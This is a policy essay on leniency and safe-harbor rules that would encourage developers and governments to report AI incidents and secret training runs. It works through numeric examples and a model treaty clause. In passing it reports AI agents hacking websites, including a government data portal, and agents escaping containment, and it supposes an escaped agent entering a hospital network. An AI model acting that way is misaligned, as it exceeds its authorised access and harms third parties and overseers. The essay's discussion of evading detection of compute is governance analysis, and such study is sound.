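Critics argue that legal protection lets careless companies avoid liability to the people they have harmed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, made a similar argument in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published the day after the task force's advice. EPIC called a Senate telecommunications security bill, which would limit technology companies' liability and states' power to sue them, dangerous at a time when AI systems are finding software weaknesses at an alarming pace. The argument also applies to AI developers. If lawsuits are one of the few things that make companies careful, it seems perverse to limit them when the risk is greatest.

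One reply is that a victim who never learns of the harm can't sue anyway. If the victim of the agent that caused $10 million of damage had a 20% chance of discovering the cause by itself, it could expect to recover $2 million on average. If a safe harbor capped damages at $2 million for developers that report, the developer would lose nothing on average by reporting, and the victim would get $2 million for certain and could fix the vulnerability in its systems. But a legislature has to set the same cap for a victim with a 60% chance of finding out, which could have expected $6 million and would lose most of that.

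A narrower protection would make only the report itself inadmissible, as the 2022 law does. The victim's lawyers could still demand the logs and question the engineers, and they would know what to look for if the safe harbor required the developer to tell the victim about the incident. This preserves more of the victim's claim, so it reassures the developer less.

Waiving only government penalties would best satisfy objections like EPIC's, but it would achieve the least. American fines for failing to report are so small, and apply to so few incidents, that waiving them changes almost nothing. Lawsuits are the larger cost, so protection has to cover them in some form to change a developer's decision about whether to report.

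A safe harbor could protect developers that report incidents from punitive damages, which American courts can add to compensation when a company has been reckless. The developers would still have to compensate victims in full. Similarly, a 2004 statute removed triple damages for companies that confess to cartels. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim for compensation and could owe another $30 million in punitive damages. If it reports, it would pay $10 million. If it stays silent, it would risk paying $40 million, so it should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Without the safe harbor, reporting could also cost $40 million, so only a developer certain of being caught would have a reason to report.

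## Whether leniency could work in an AI agreement between states

Domestic law can get an AI accident reported to the developer's own government. An agreement between states would also need that government to tell the other states and to admit its own violations of the agreement.

No such agreement exists, but the proposals for one have a lot in common. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed those made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They recommend a treaty under which developers above the limit must undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Suppose states signed this treaty and also agreed to declare their large computing clusters and to report serious incidents. A leniency clause would offer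 a smaller penalty to anyone who reported their own violation. It would bring in useful confessions, without doing more harm than good, only if six things were true:

1. At first, only the violator knows about some serious violations.
2. The agreement carries a penalty worth escaping.
3. A violator that stays silent expects a real chance of discovery.
4. Everyone who can punish the violator can also commit to the discount.
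5. Exposure doesn't cost the violator more than the discount saves.
6. The discount doesn't make violations more attractive.

The answers depend on who is reporting. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Under an agreement, OpenAI might report this to the US government, which might then report OpenAI to Australia. A government could also have to report its own program, for example if its defense ministry had secretly trained a model above the limit.

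### Violations that only the violator knows about

Developers' late disclosures of agent breakouts in 2026 show that a company can know about a serious event weeks before anyone else does. A breach of a training limit would be even harder for outsiders to notice, because it has no victim. A satellite can show that a data center exists, but not what its chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore separates finding the chips from checking how their owners use them. It aims only to check that nobody uses the chips for large training runs, because people don't understand AI's dangers well enough to verify a ban on dangerous development itself.

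Limiting models' capabilities instead of computation would make outsiders depend more on the developer for information. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, in which changes to the prompts can significantly alter a model's results. A developer that runs a test twice and gets one alarming score may be the only party that knows, and it can convince itself that the other score was correct.

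Skeptics can answer that the largest training runs are too big to hide, so American and Chinese intelligence agencies would learn of each other's without any confession. Whether that is true depends on the agreement's limit on training computation. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that speed, a run of 10²¹ operations takes one chip about a month, while a run of 10²⁵ takes 10,000 chips about a month and draws around 15 megawatts, as much as a small town.

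A strict limit creates more possible violators than any intelligence agency can watch, while a loose one applies only to projects large enough to detect. Large projects may also become harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the growing success of decentralized training, which is spread over many smaller clusters, as a challenge for inspectors.

Governments know much less about their companies' violations than about their own. A government learns of a company's breakout only if the company, a victim or a researcher speaks up. If nobody does, the government has nothing to report, however much the agreement reduces penalties for self-reporting.

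### Penalties in the agreements of late 2026

Governments reached three international understandings on AI in the autumn of 2026. A leniency clause would be pointless in all of them, because none has a penalty to reduce. Existing penalties apply to companies rather than states.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and dialogue (September) | Warnings about AI incidents and talks on risks | None announced |
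| US–China understanding on military AI (November) | Human involvement in major military decisions | None announced |
| Paris Declaration (November) | Information sharing, evaluation, whistleblower protection | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| American export controls | Licenses for advanced chips | Fines, export bans and prosecution |

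At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

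Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

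The Paris pledges are more detailed but no more binding. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six governments and ten companies. The signatories made general commitments to information sharing and early warning. On serious incidents, they only recognized the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué specified no sanctions.

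The channel and the pledges can still be useful, because a government that wants to warn another about an escaped agent needs a contact there and doesn't need immunity.

A future agreement could use penalties that governments already have. The United States licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to Chinese buyers, and could cancel those licenses if China broke the agreement. But Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, so losing access to them would be a mild penalty. The Commerce Department also tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, although China had broken no AI agreement. A country that expects tighter controls whatever it does has no reason to confess to avoid them.

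The usual international penalty isn't available against the two leading AI powers, because each can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

The strongest threat against a state that cheats is probably that the other side would stop complying. If the United States caught China training a model above the limit, it would probably abandon the limit too, and China would lose the benefit of American restraint. A leniency clause could therefore be a promise to stay in the agreement after the other side confesses. Even a state that cheats would value this promise, because it gains most when the other side complies.

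Neither the United States nor China seems close to accepting penalties. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but that falls well short of agreeing to sanctions. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

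An agreement could more easily require each member to punish its own companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass criminal laws against chemical weapons. The EU's fines are already large enough to give a developer a reason to seek leniency, but American fines for failing to report are too small. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but standards don't create a penalty unless a law or contract makes them binding.

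### How likely a silent violator is to be caught

None of the three understandings gives anyone a right to inspect another country's data centers. For now, a state that exceeded a training limit could be exposed only by spies, researchers or its own staff.

Researchers have proposed many ways to make discovery of a violation more likely. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), infrared imaging can detect heat from concealed data centers, and governments can track key components through customs records. Suppliers' documents could also help, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, interviews with researchers, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. Arms control treaties from SALT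 I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and forbade interference with that monitoring.

Remote detection can work well for nuclear tests. An international network of monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). A forbidden training run would be harder to detect remotely because it uses electricity and gives off heat like any other computing, while a nuclear explosion sends out a signal that few other events resemble.

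Even advocates of strict limits doubt that governments would find every violation. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a technical body rely mainly on member states for intelligence, and it acknowledges that states may struggle to detect clandestine projects. Rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. Undeclared computing facilities, which researchers call dark compute, are another worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide some of these facilities on the seabed, though it is unclear whether they could build there at the scale needed to train a leading model.

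Suppose 300 engineers, builders and buyers know about a covert program, and each has a 0.3% chance a year of telling an outsider. If they act independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them talks within the year. The draft treaty anticipates that some insiders will come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. But a defense ministry can vet its staff and imprison those who talk. If that cuts each person's chance to 0.03%, the chance that anyone talks falls to about 9%. Companies can't threaten their staff as severely, so a developer should worry more than a government that an employee will talk.

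The autumn pledge most relevant to detection is the Paris signatories' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. It would mainly help employees in the countries that signed, which do not include those with the largest AI programs.

A violation that is detected may still go unpunished. An intelligence agency that learns of a secret computing cluster from an intercepted call may say nothing, because an accusation would reveal the source. Its government might raise the matter privately and use it to win a concession on another issue. A state that expects this will judge a penalty to be much less likely than detection, and so will have less reason to confess.

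### Who could promise not to punish

States can credibly promise each other leniency if they write it into the treaty before anyone confesses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did for members that declared their stockpiles.

That promise covered nearly everything a declaring state had to fear. Leniency would be harder to offer under an AI agreement, because other bodies control the worst punishments. A treaty council could vote to waive its own sanctions, but the US Commerce Department could still cut off chips, Congress could impose tariffs, and victims could sue. A president could promise to hold all of them back, but could not bind the next president.

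The two governments have had trouble committing themselves even on easier subjects. Their militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents since at least Xi's visit to Washington in September, when Beijing revealed it. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited a November report that progress had been slow amid differing views within the US administration.

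On the other hand, military contacts between the two countries did grow during the autumn. Defense officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. These contacts suggest that the governments could start with a promise that is easy to keep, such as not using a warning sent through the AI incident channel as grounds for sanctions. If both kept this promise over several minor incidents, a promise of leniency for reported violations would become easier to believe. A government that broke the first promise could impose sanctions once, but it would probably receive no more warnings.

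Developers have a better chance of a binding promise, because a legislature can change what prosecutors and courts do, though only in its own country. If the US government passed OpenAI's report to Australia, an American safe harbor wouldn't stop an Australian prosecutor from using it. The Paris signatories also want laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", which could make foreign lawsuits easier.

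A developer that expects other governments to receive its report and use it against the developer has a reason not to tell even its own government. Rewarding governments for passing on reports could therefore reduce the number of reports they receive. Cartel authorities avoid this problem by asking for the applicant's consent, but for AI incidents waiting for consent would be too slow, and a developer could refuse. A better rule would let a government pass on the report immediately, but only to governments that had agreed to the same limits on its use.

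### What exposure costs

Even with full immunity, a state gains by confessing only if the chance of discovery is above C/(F + C), where F is the penalty and C is the loss from exposure. Suppose a state would lose 20 from the penalty for its secret program and 80 from exposure, which would show its rival how far ahead it was and where its chips were. It should confess only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 80%. With 300 insiders and the more pessimistic assumption about their loyalty, the chance of discovery was 59%, so confessing would not be worthwhile.

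A government that reports a company's violation has less to lose than one that reports its own. If reporting spared it the same penalty of 20 but still left it with a loss of 10 from embarrassment and compensation, it should report when the chance of discovery was above a third.

Disclosing some incidents helps the state responsible. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't deliberately attacking, according to The Straits Times. If an American company's agents entered the control systems of a Chinese power grid, China might find the intrusion within hours and prepare to retaliate. The US government would then want to explain at once, even without the offer of a reduced penalty.

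Leniency would therefore be least useful where the other side can see the damage, and most useful for hidden programs, where confessing would harm the state most. A state could limit that harm by disclosing less. It might report that it had exceeded the limit, when, and by how much, but withhold the location of the cluster, the code and the model itself. Its rival would then have to trust the report, and after Libya's incomplete renunciation in 2003 it would be right to ask for more. But a full account could show the rival what to attack, as Iran has reason to fear.

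*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that a change of leadership can lead a state to reveal a secret program, as when new governments in Libya and Syria revealed hidden chemical weapons. Nobody can plan when such a change will happen, but a standing leniency clause would at least be in place when it did.

If a developer reports its own violation, a legislature can limit the damages the developer owes and keep its methods confidential. It can't make customers stay, but most developers would probably find that loss bearable compared with the harm of revealing a military program.

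### Keeping what the violation gained

A state that trains a forbidden model and then confesses still has the model. For example, a secret run might put a state 12 months ahead. If the agreement made it stop training for 36 months when inspectors caught it, but for only 6 months when it confessed, it could confess and still be 6 months ahead. Any state could then plan to break the limit and confess.

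To remove that profit, the clause would have to make the confessor stop for at least 12 months, but the longer pause deters some from confessing. With a 6-month pause, confessing is better than staying silent if the chance of discovery is above one in six, but with a 12-month pause the chance has to be above one in three. The EPA faces the same trade-off when it recovers the money that a polluter saved.

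A pause also may not undo the gain. Anyone can copy a trained model onto a few drives, and no inspector can prove that the last copy is gone. During the pause, the state could use the model to write software or plan its next run. Undeclared chips are easier to deal with, because the state can give up its gain by handing them over or putting them under monitoring. So a reduced penalty is safer for hidden chips than for a finished training run, and safer for a run stopped halfway than for one that is complete or whose model the state has already used.

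Reducing penalties for self-reporting also does little to encourage violations that nobody planned. Developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit on training computation has to fall over time. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who argue for revising limits as often as every couple of months. A developer could start a training run lawfully in March and be in violation by May. A transition period might be a simpler way to handle such cases than a reduced penalty.

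### Which conditions fail for each reporter

| Condition | A developer tells its government | A government reports a developer | A government reports its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the violator knows | Often | Only if the developer has told it | Often, if the program is small or dispersed |
| A penalty worth escaping | Yes in the EU, hardly in the US | No | No, apart from the other side's withdrawal |
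| A real chance of discovery | Yes, through staff, victims and researchers | Yes, for the same reasons | Doubtful for a well-guarded program |
| A believable promise | At home, by statute | Not yet | Hardly, between rivals |
| Exposure costs less than the discount saves | If the law limits lawsuits | Usually | Seldom |
| No added temptation | Yes for accidents | Mostly | Only for hardware and unfinished runs |

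Legislatures could fix most of the failures of leniency for developers by raising the penalty for not reporting, limiting the use of reports in court and agreeing on the terms with other governments. Each of these measures has a precedent in competition or aviation law.

Leniency would usually offer little to a government that reports a developer, because the government has little liability to reduce. Under the general rules of international law, a state answers for a private company's conduct mainly if it directed the company or failed in a duty to prevent the harm. An agreement could create a violation by requiring prompt reports, but a discount would then help only governments that reported late, as it would with developers. A promise that a prompt report wouldn't count as an admission of fault would probably do more to encourage reporting. Reporting is harder for a government that is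 also the developer's customer. If an escaped agent came from a model that the defense ministry was using, reporting the company would expose a military program.

The problems with leniency compound when a government runs the secret program itself. Exposure does the most damage in this case, the staff are the least likely to talk, and the only party able to impose a serious penalty is the rival that the program was meant to beat. Even full immunity can't solve these problems. Better inspection or a much larger penalty might, but states would first have to agree to them.

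### Two powers and the race to confess

In a cartel, each member's confession makes silence more dangerous for the others, because it includes evidence against them. Two governments that each broke a training limit in secret would have no such evidence against each other. Suppose each would lose 40 from a penalty and 60 from exposure, and thinks there is a 30% chance of discovery. Each would lose 30 on average by staying silent and 60 by confessing with immunity, which removes only the penalty. If the United States confessed, China might face more pressure to admit inspectors, and its chance of discovery might rise to 45%. China would then lose 45 on average by staying silent, which is still less than 60, so it would not confess.

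Disclosing first would also be a mistake, because the second government could study the first one's secrets before deciding whether to reveal its own. In a cartel, by contrast, the company that waits pays the full fine.

Spying doesn't create a race to confess either. If American agencies found a Chinese violation, the United States could announce it without confessing to anything. And if each government knew that the other was cheating, both might prefer to say nothing and continue, like companies that keep prices high without discussing it.

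Those who help a state cheat could race to report it. A state that wants computing power outside its declared clusters may need a chip distributor and a company in another country to run the data center, and each would know about the other. Suppose the data center company faces a fine of $100 million, plus $20 million in other losses that immunity would not remove, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the authorities will find out if nobody reports. If it trusts the distributor to stay silent, its own silence costs it $12 million on average, while confessing with immunity costs $20 million. But if only the first to report gets immunity, and the company would beat the distributor only half the time if both reported, it should report once it sees more than about a 14% chance that the distributor will.

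Governments could increase that suspicion with sting operations, since a company that can't tell real customers from undercover agents will be slower to trust its customers or its partners. They could also offer this immunity before the two powers agree on anything, because they already have penalties to waive, such as those under American export controls.

This race would expose a state's secret program only while the program needed outsiders. A government that could equip a domestic data center with its own chips and staff it with its own officials would have no outside partner who could report it. Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip supply, though he thinks it is many years behind.

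## How a leniency clause could be written

Two draft AI treaties set out their obligations article by article, and neither offers a smaller penalty to a government that reports its own violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is meant to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) kept. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same limit.

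| | 2025 draft | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A register of every cluster above 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, within 120 days | The size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware |
| A government finds dangerous AI work on its territory | If it is a training run above the limits, it must report it to a technical body and halt it | It must report the suspects to the UN Security Council |
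| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, confidential channels and asylum | "Appropriate protections" |
| Response to a violation | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Negotiation between the governments concerned |
| Smaller penalty for reporting oneself | None | None |

The 2025 draft requires a government to report its own forbidden runs but sets no deadline and offers no benefit for doing so. Another article presumes that any unauthorized run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that reports a rogue laboratory is admitting to what the agreement exists to prevent. Sabotage and strikes must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended. This gives some protection to a government that reports a run and halts it, but a government caught by inspectors could use the same rule.

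The 2025 draft gives individuals more protection. It forbids members to dismiss, prosecute or imprison people in retaliation for giving credible evidence of a violation in good faith. It doesn't exclude people who took part in the violation, so an engineer on a hidden project might escape punishment by reporting it, although the government could say it was prosecuting the engineer for working on the project. Members would also set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally discover a forbidden technique, but the same article requires penalties for forbidden research and makes no exception for researchers who use the channel.

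In Miotti's draft, governments "self-report" their hardware, but this is a routine declaration. The draft has no scale of penalties that a leniency clause could reduce.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Five of the proposals include whistleblower protections, but the paper's tables have no entry for rewarding a violator that reports itself. This is only weak evidence about the proposals' legal terms, because the paper compares technical measures, not penalties. It also suggests that "other incentives to surface hidden data centers" could supplement detection.

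### A model clause and a test case

The clause below does not appear in any of these drafts. It combines elements of rules on cartels, pollution, exports and aviation, and is written to fit the 2025 draft. Its numbers are untested illustrations.

1. A government may report a violation by itself or by anyone under its authority. It must halt the violation at once.
2. It sends a first notice within five days of learning of the violation and a full account within 90 days.
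3. The penalty falls by 75% if the notice arrives before another member raises a formal concern, and by 20% if it arrives later but before inspectors do.
4. The head of the technical body decides whether the report meets the conditions, and no member can veto the decision.
5. A government that knew of a violation and stayed silent pays 50% more than the ordinary penalty.
6. A government loses the reduction if it lies in its report or keeps what it gained. If it has had a reduction in the past five years, it gets at most 20%.
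7. Members may not use the report, or evidence they found only because of it, against the government that sent it.
8. The technical body tells members what happened and on what scale, but not where or by what methods.
9. For 120 days after the agreement takes effect, owners can declare chips without any penalty for having them.

Suppose a government learns that a state laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, on 2,000 undeclared chips. The run took about two and a half weeks. The ordinary penalty is 100, and exposure would cause the government a further loss of 20.

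The cluster draws about two megawatts, which makes it hard to find in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches these images for data centers. It found every one above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The government therefore puts the chance of discovery at 10%. It would raise this to 40% if one of the laboratory's engineers moved abroad, and to 70% if another member raised a formal concern.

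| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Smallest discount that makes reporting worthwhile | The same, if silence costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | None is enough | None is enough |
| 40% | 48 | 72% | 52% |
| 70% | 84 | 36% | 1% |

If the government thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, it stays quiet, because it would lose 20 by reporting even with full immunity. Full immunity would be just enough to make it report if the penalty for silence were 180, or if confidential handling reduced that loss to 12. The clause offers neither, so the government would not report this run until something made discovery more likely. With the 75% reduction and the heavier penalty for silence, it should report once it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 26%.

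### Who may report and who decides

The clause lets any number of governments qualify, because governments with separate secret programs, unlike cartel members, have no reason to race one another to report first. First-come immunity for companies that help governments cheat would belong in member countries' own laws.

A drafter could also let a company apply directly to the technical body without going through its government. That would help when the government is hiding the violation, but few governments would sign a treaty that invited their companies to do this. The whistleblower article already gives employees a direct route, and their reports make it riskier for the government to stay silent. MIRI's drafters also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

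The 2025 draft puts the United States and China on an executive council that acts by consensus, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. If a reduction needed the council's approval, a rival could refuse it after reading the confession. The annotated treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* widens the vote, because its Article III has a conference of all members consider compliance matters that the council refers to it. Russia faced a similar problem in 1995, when its competitors in the market for ozone-depleting chemicals helped decide the consequences of its early warning. The best evidence for making the reduction automatic is that applications to the American cartel program rose sharply after prosecutors gave up their discretion in 1993.

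The consensus rule probably also lets either power block a finding against itself. The penalty each government would want to avoid is whatever the other would do on its own, so both would care most about paragraph 7.

### What counts as prompt

EPA's reporting deadline runs from when any employee suspects a violation, which would be too strict for a government because it has far more employees than a factory. If the deadline ran from when a minister learned of the violation, officials would have a reason not to tell ministers. A compromise is to count from when the national authority responsible for the agreement learns of the violation, and to require the government to state in its full account who else knew and when. The 2025 draft gives a government five days to answer another member's concern, so a government should be able to send a short notice in the same time.

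No reporting deadline would be short enough to stop a large run before it broke the limit. By the 2025 draft's figures, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, and 100,000 reach it in under three hours. Prompt reporting can still prevent further training and use of the model, so the clause requires an immediate halt.

The first notice would serve as the clause's marker and give the size of the run, when it happened and confirmation that it has stopped. The 2025 draft already requires governments to update their chip registers every 90 days, so the full account could be due on the same schedule. The Commerce Department allows exporters 180 days for theirs, but a rival that has heard of a forbidden model is unlikely to wait that long.

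Governments may dispute whether a notice came first. An intelligence agency that already knew of the run may not raise a formal concern, for fear of exposing its source. It could instead leave a sealed, dated file with the technical body, which would open it only if the other government reports a run. If the file describes the same run, the reduction falls to 20%. No published draft includes this device, and agencies might not trust the technical body with their files.

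### The size of the reduction

Full immunity would attract more reports than a 75% reduction. With the heavier penalty for silence, it would make reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is above about 12%, compared with 26% under the 75% reduction. But a government planning a forbidden run would then know that it could report itself and lose only the 20 from exposure, instead of 45 under the 75% reduction.

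A drafter might reserve immunity for governments that didn't know about the violation, since leniency can't encourage a violation that the government didn't plan. But a government's ignorance is hard to prove. In 2004, South Korea blamed its scientists for undeclared nuclear experiments, and any government in that position would have reason to do the same.

The reduction for late reports has to be small, or governments will wait to report until another member raises a concern. Suppose there is a 57% chance that another member raises a concern and a 70% chance that inspectors then find the run, which together make up the 40% chance of discovery. Reporting now costs 45. If the late reduction were 60%, a government that reported only after a concern was raised would face a cost of 60 in 57% of cases, or 34 on average, so it would do better to wait. With a 20% reduction, waiting costs 57 on average,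 so reporting now is better.

But a 20% reduction is too small to work by itself. Once another member has raised a concern, reporting costs 100, while silence costs only 84 under the ordinary penalty. The heavier penalty raises the cost of silence to 119, which makes a late report worthwhile again. The heavier penalty should apply only to a government that knew of the violation, and governments should also have a duty to look for violations. Without that duty, a government would be safer not knowing what its laboratories are doing, as with environmental audits.

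Percentage reductions suit penalties that members can count, such as months without training, chips to surrender or the length of sanctions, but not a loss of reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations if they couldn't switch off one another's data centers. Members could offer these powers a milder official description instead, recording a reported training run as a corrected declaration and keeping the word "violation" for runs that others discovered. Inspectors also treated it as a correction when Libya's new government disclosed hidden chemical weapons in 2011.

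### What the clause never forgives

The clause forgives part of the penalty for past concealment but nothing for lies in the report itself. If inspectors later found a second cluster that the report had left out, the government would owe the full penalty for both. If the treaty instead refused any reduction for deliberate concealment, as EPA does for violations that cause serious harm, it would leave little besides clerical errors to forgive, because almost any undeclared cluster of 2,000 chips has been deliberately concealed. EPA's experience suggests that governments would then report mostly missing forms.

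A government that has already had a reduction can still get a 20% reduction for reporting a second violation. This is a compromise between encouraging repeated violations and removing the reason to report them. The 20% reduction is enough to make the government report if the chance of discovery is 70%, but not if it is 40%.

A larger discount is needed if the government must also give up what it gained from the violation. Suppose the model is worth 15 to the government, which loses it whether it reports the model or inspectors find it. At a 40% chance of discovery, the smallest discount that would make reporting worthwhile under the ordinary penalty rises from 72% to 81%, so a 75% reduction would no longer be enough. With the heavier penalty for silence, a 61% discount would be enough.

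The clause should also set a minimum penalty. If the penalty is a halt to training, it should last at least as long as the lead the government gained from its secret run. Technical experts would have to estimate that lead, and they would probably disagree.

A halt longer than the time it takes to leave the agreement would be useless. Finke recommends four months' withdrawal notice, so that members could respond if a non-member bought enough chips to catch up with them. Under that rule, a government facing a 12-month halt would do better to leave. The 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing member give up all its large clusters. A leniency clause would work better under those terms, but they would make governments more reluctant to join.

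### Secrets, and the others who could punish

Under the 2025 draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so a confession by either one would go to its main rival. Paragraph 8 would need an exception to that rule.

Other members could be assured that a run had stopped without learning the laboratory's location. The 2025 draft provides for challenge inspections by teams that both the inspected government and the government requesting the visit have approved, and the inspectors pass on only what bears on the agreement. A similar team could visit the laboratory, confirm that the run had stopped and report nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union went further under the START I treaty of 1991, exchanging the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. But each already knew from satellites where most of the other's missile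 silos were, whereas rivals would not already know the location of a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips.

The 2025 draft lets any member carry out sabotage or strikes on its own judgment, and the council reviews them only afterwards, so a promise by the council alone would not be enough. Paragraph 7 would have to bind every member, and each would have to pass a law keeping the report out of its courts, as the United States has done for some reports of cyberattacks. The paragraph could not bind governments outside the agreement. Members could also still act on what they had learned without admitting it. A rival might, for example, tighten its chip controls a month later and give another reason.

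### An opening window for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most existing chips would enter monitoring through the declarations governments make when they join. There are about 20.2 million chips used for advanced AI worldwide, and researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Further tracing would probably leave around a million unaccounted for. Some of these would be smuggled chips, and the 2025 draft estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have reached China that way.

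Someone who owns smuggled chips has a reason to hide them, because declaring them means admitting to the smuggling. The 2025 draft suggests buying chips from their owners or subsidizing their electricity, but it doesn't release anyone from penalties for how they got the chips. Paragraph 9 would add that release, which should exclude chips acquired after governments sign the agreement. Otherwise, traders could buy smuggled chips to sell to the government. The WTO protected its 1995 notification window in a similar way, by excluding recently adopted measures.

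The release should also cover possession only, so owners would have to obey the training limit from the first day. By the 2025 draft's estimates, 100 H100s could reach the forbidden training total in about 117 days, just inside the 120-day window.

One alternative is to give large clusters less time than small ones. An appendix to the 2025 draft would have owners register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 chips by day 10, 100 chips by day 100, and 16 chips in the second year. The most dangerous clusters would be registered first, and their owners need the least persuading because those clusters are the easiest to find. The drafters warn that staged deadlines could give governments more time to hide chips.

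The American offshore account programs showed that people wait if they expect another amnesty. Governments might find it easier to refuse a second amnesty for chips than for bank accounts. If they track every new chip from the factory, as the 2025 draft requires, the hidden stock can only shrink, so they would gain less each year from reopening the window. States that join later would still need their own window. Inspections should start when the window opens, because fear of discovery has led to more confessions than deadlines have.

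### Incidents without fault

Suppose instead that the laboratory obeyed every limit, but one of its AI agents escaped during a test and entered a hospital network in another country. The laboratory's government has broken no rule, so it needs protection for reporting the escape rather than a reduced penalty.

Miotti's draft includes a hotline between leaders and a similar channel for developers, who would have to share evidence of dangerous AI. But neither his draft nor MIRI's bars the receiving government from using a report against whoever sent it. A separate article could require governments to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It could also provide that a report isn't an admission of fault and can't be admitted as evidence in any member's courts. A hospital harmed by an incident could still sue using other evidence.

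The reports could follow the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which aims to let countries report in a common form while keeping their own laws.

A government will often not know at first whether anyone was at fault. If the investigation found that the escaped agent ran on a model trained above the limit, the incident report should count as the first notice of that violation. The government would then owe 25 instead of 100 for the forbidden run, and nothing for the escape. Without this rule, its lawyers would want to finish their own investigation before anyone warned the hospital.
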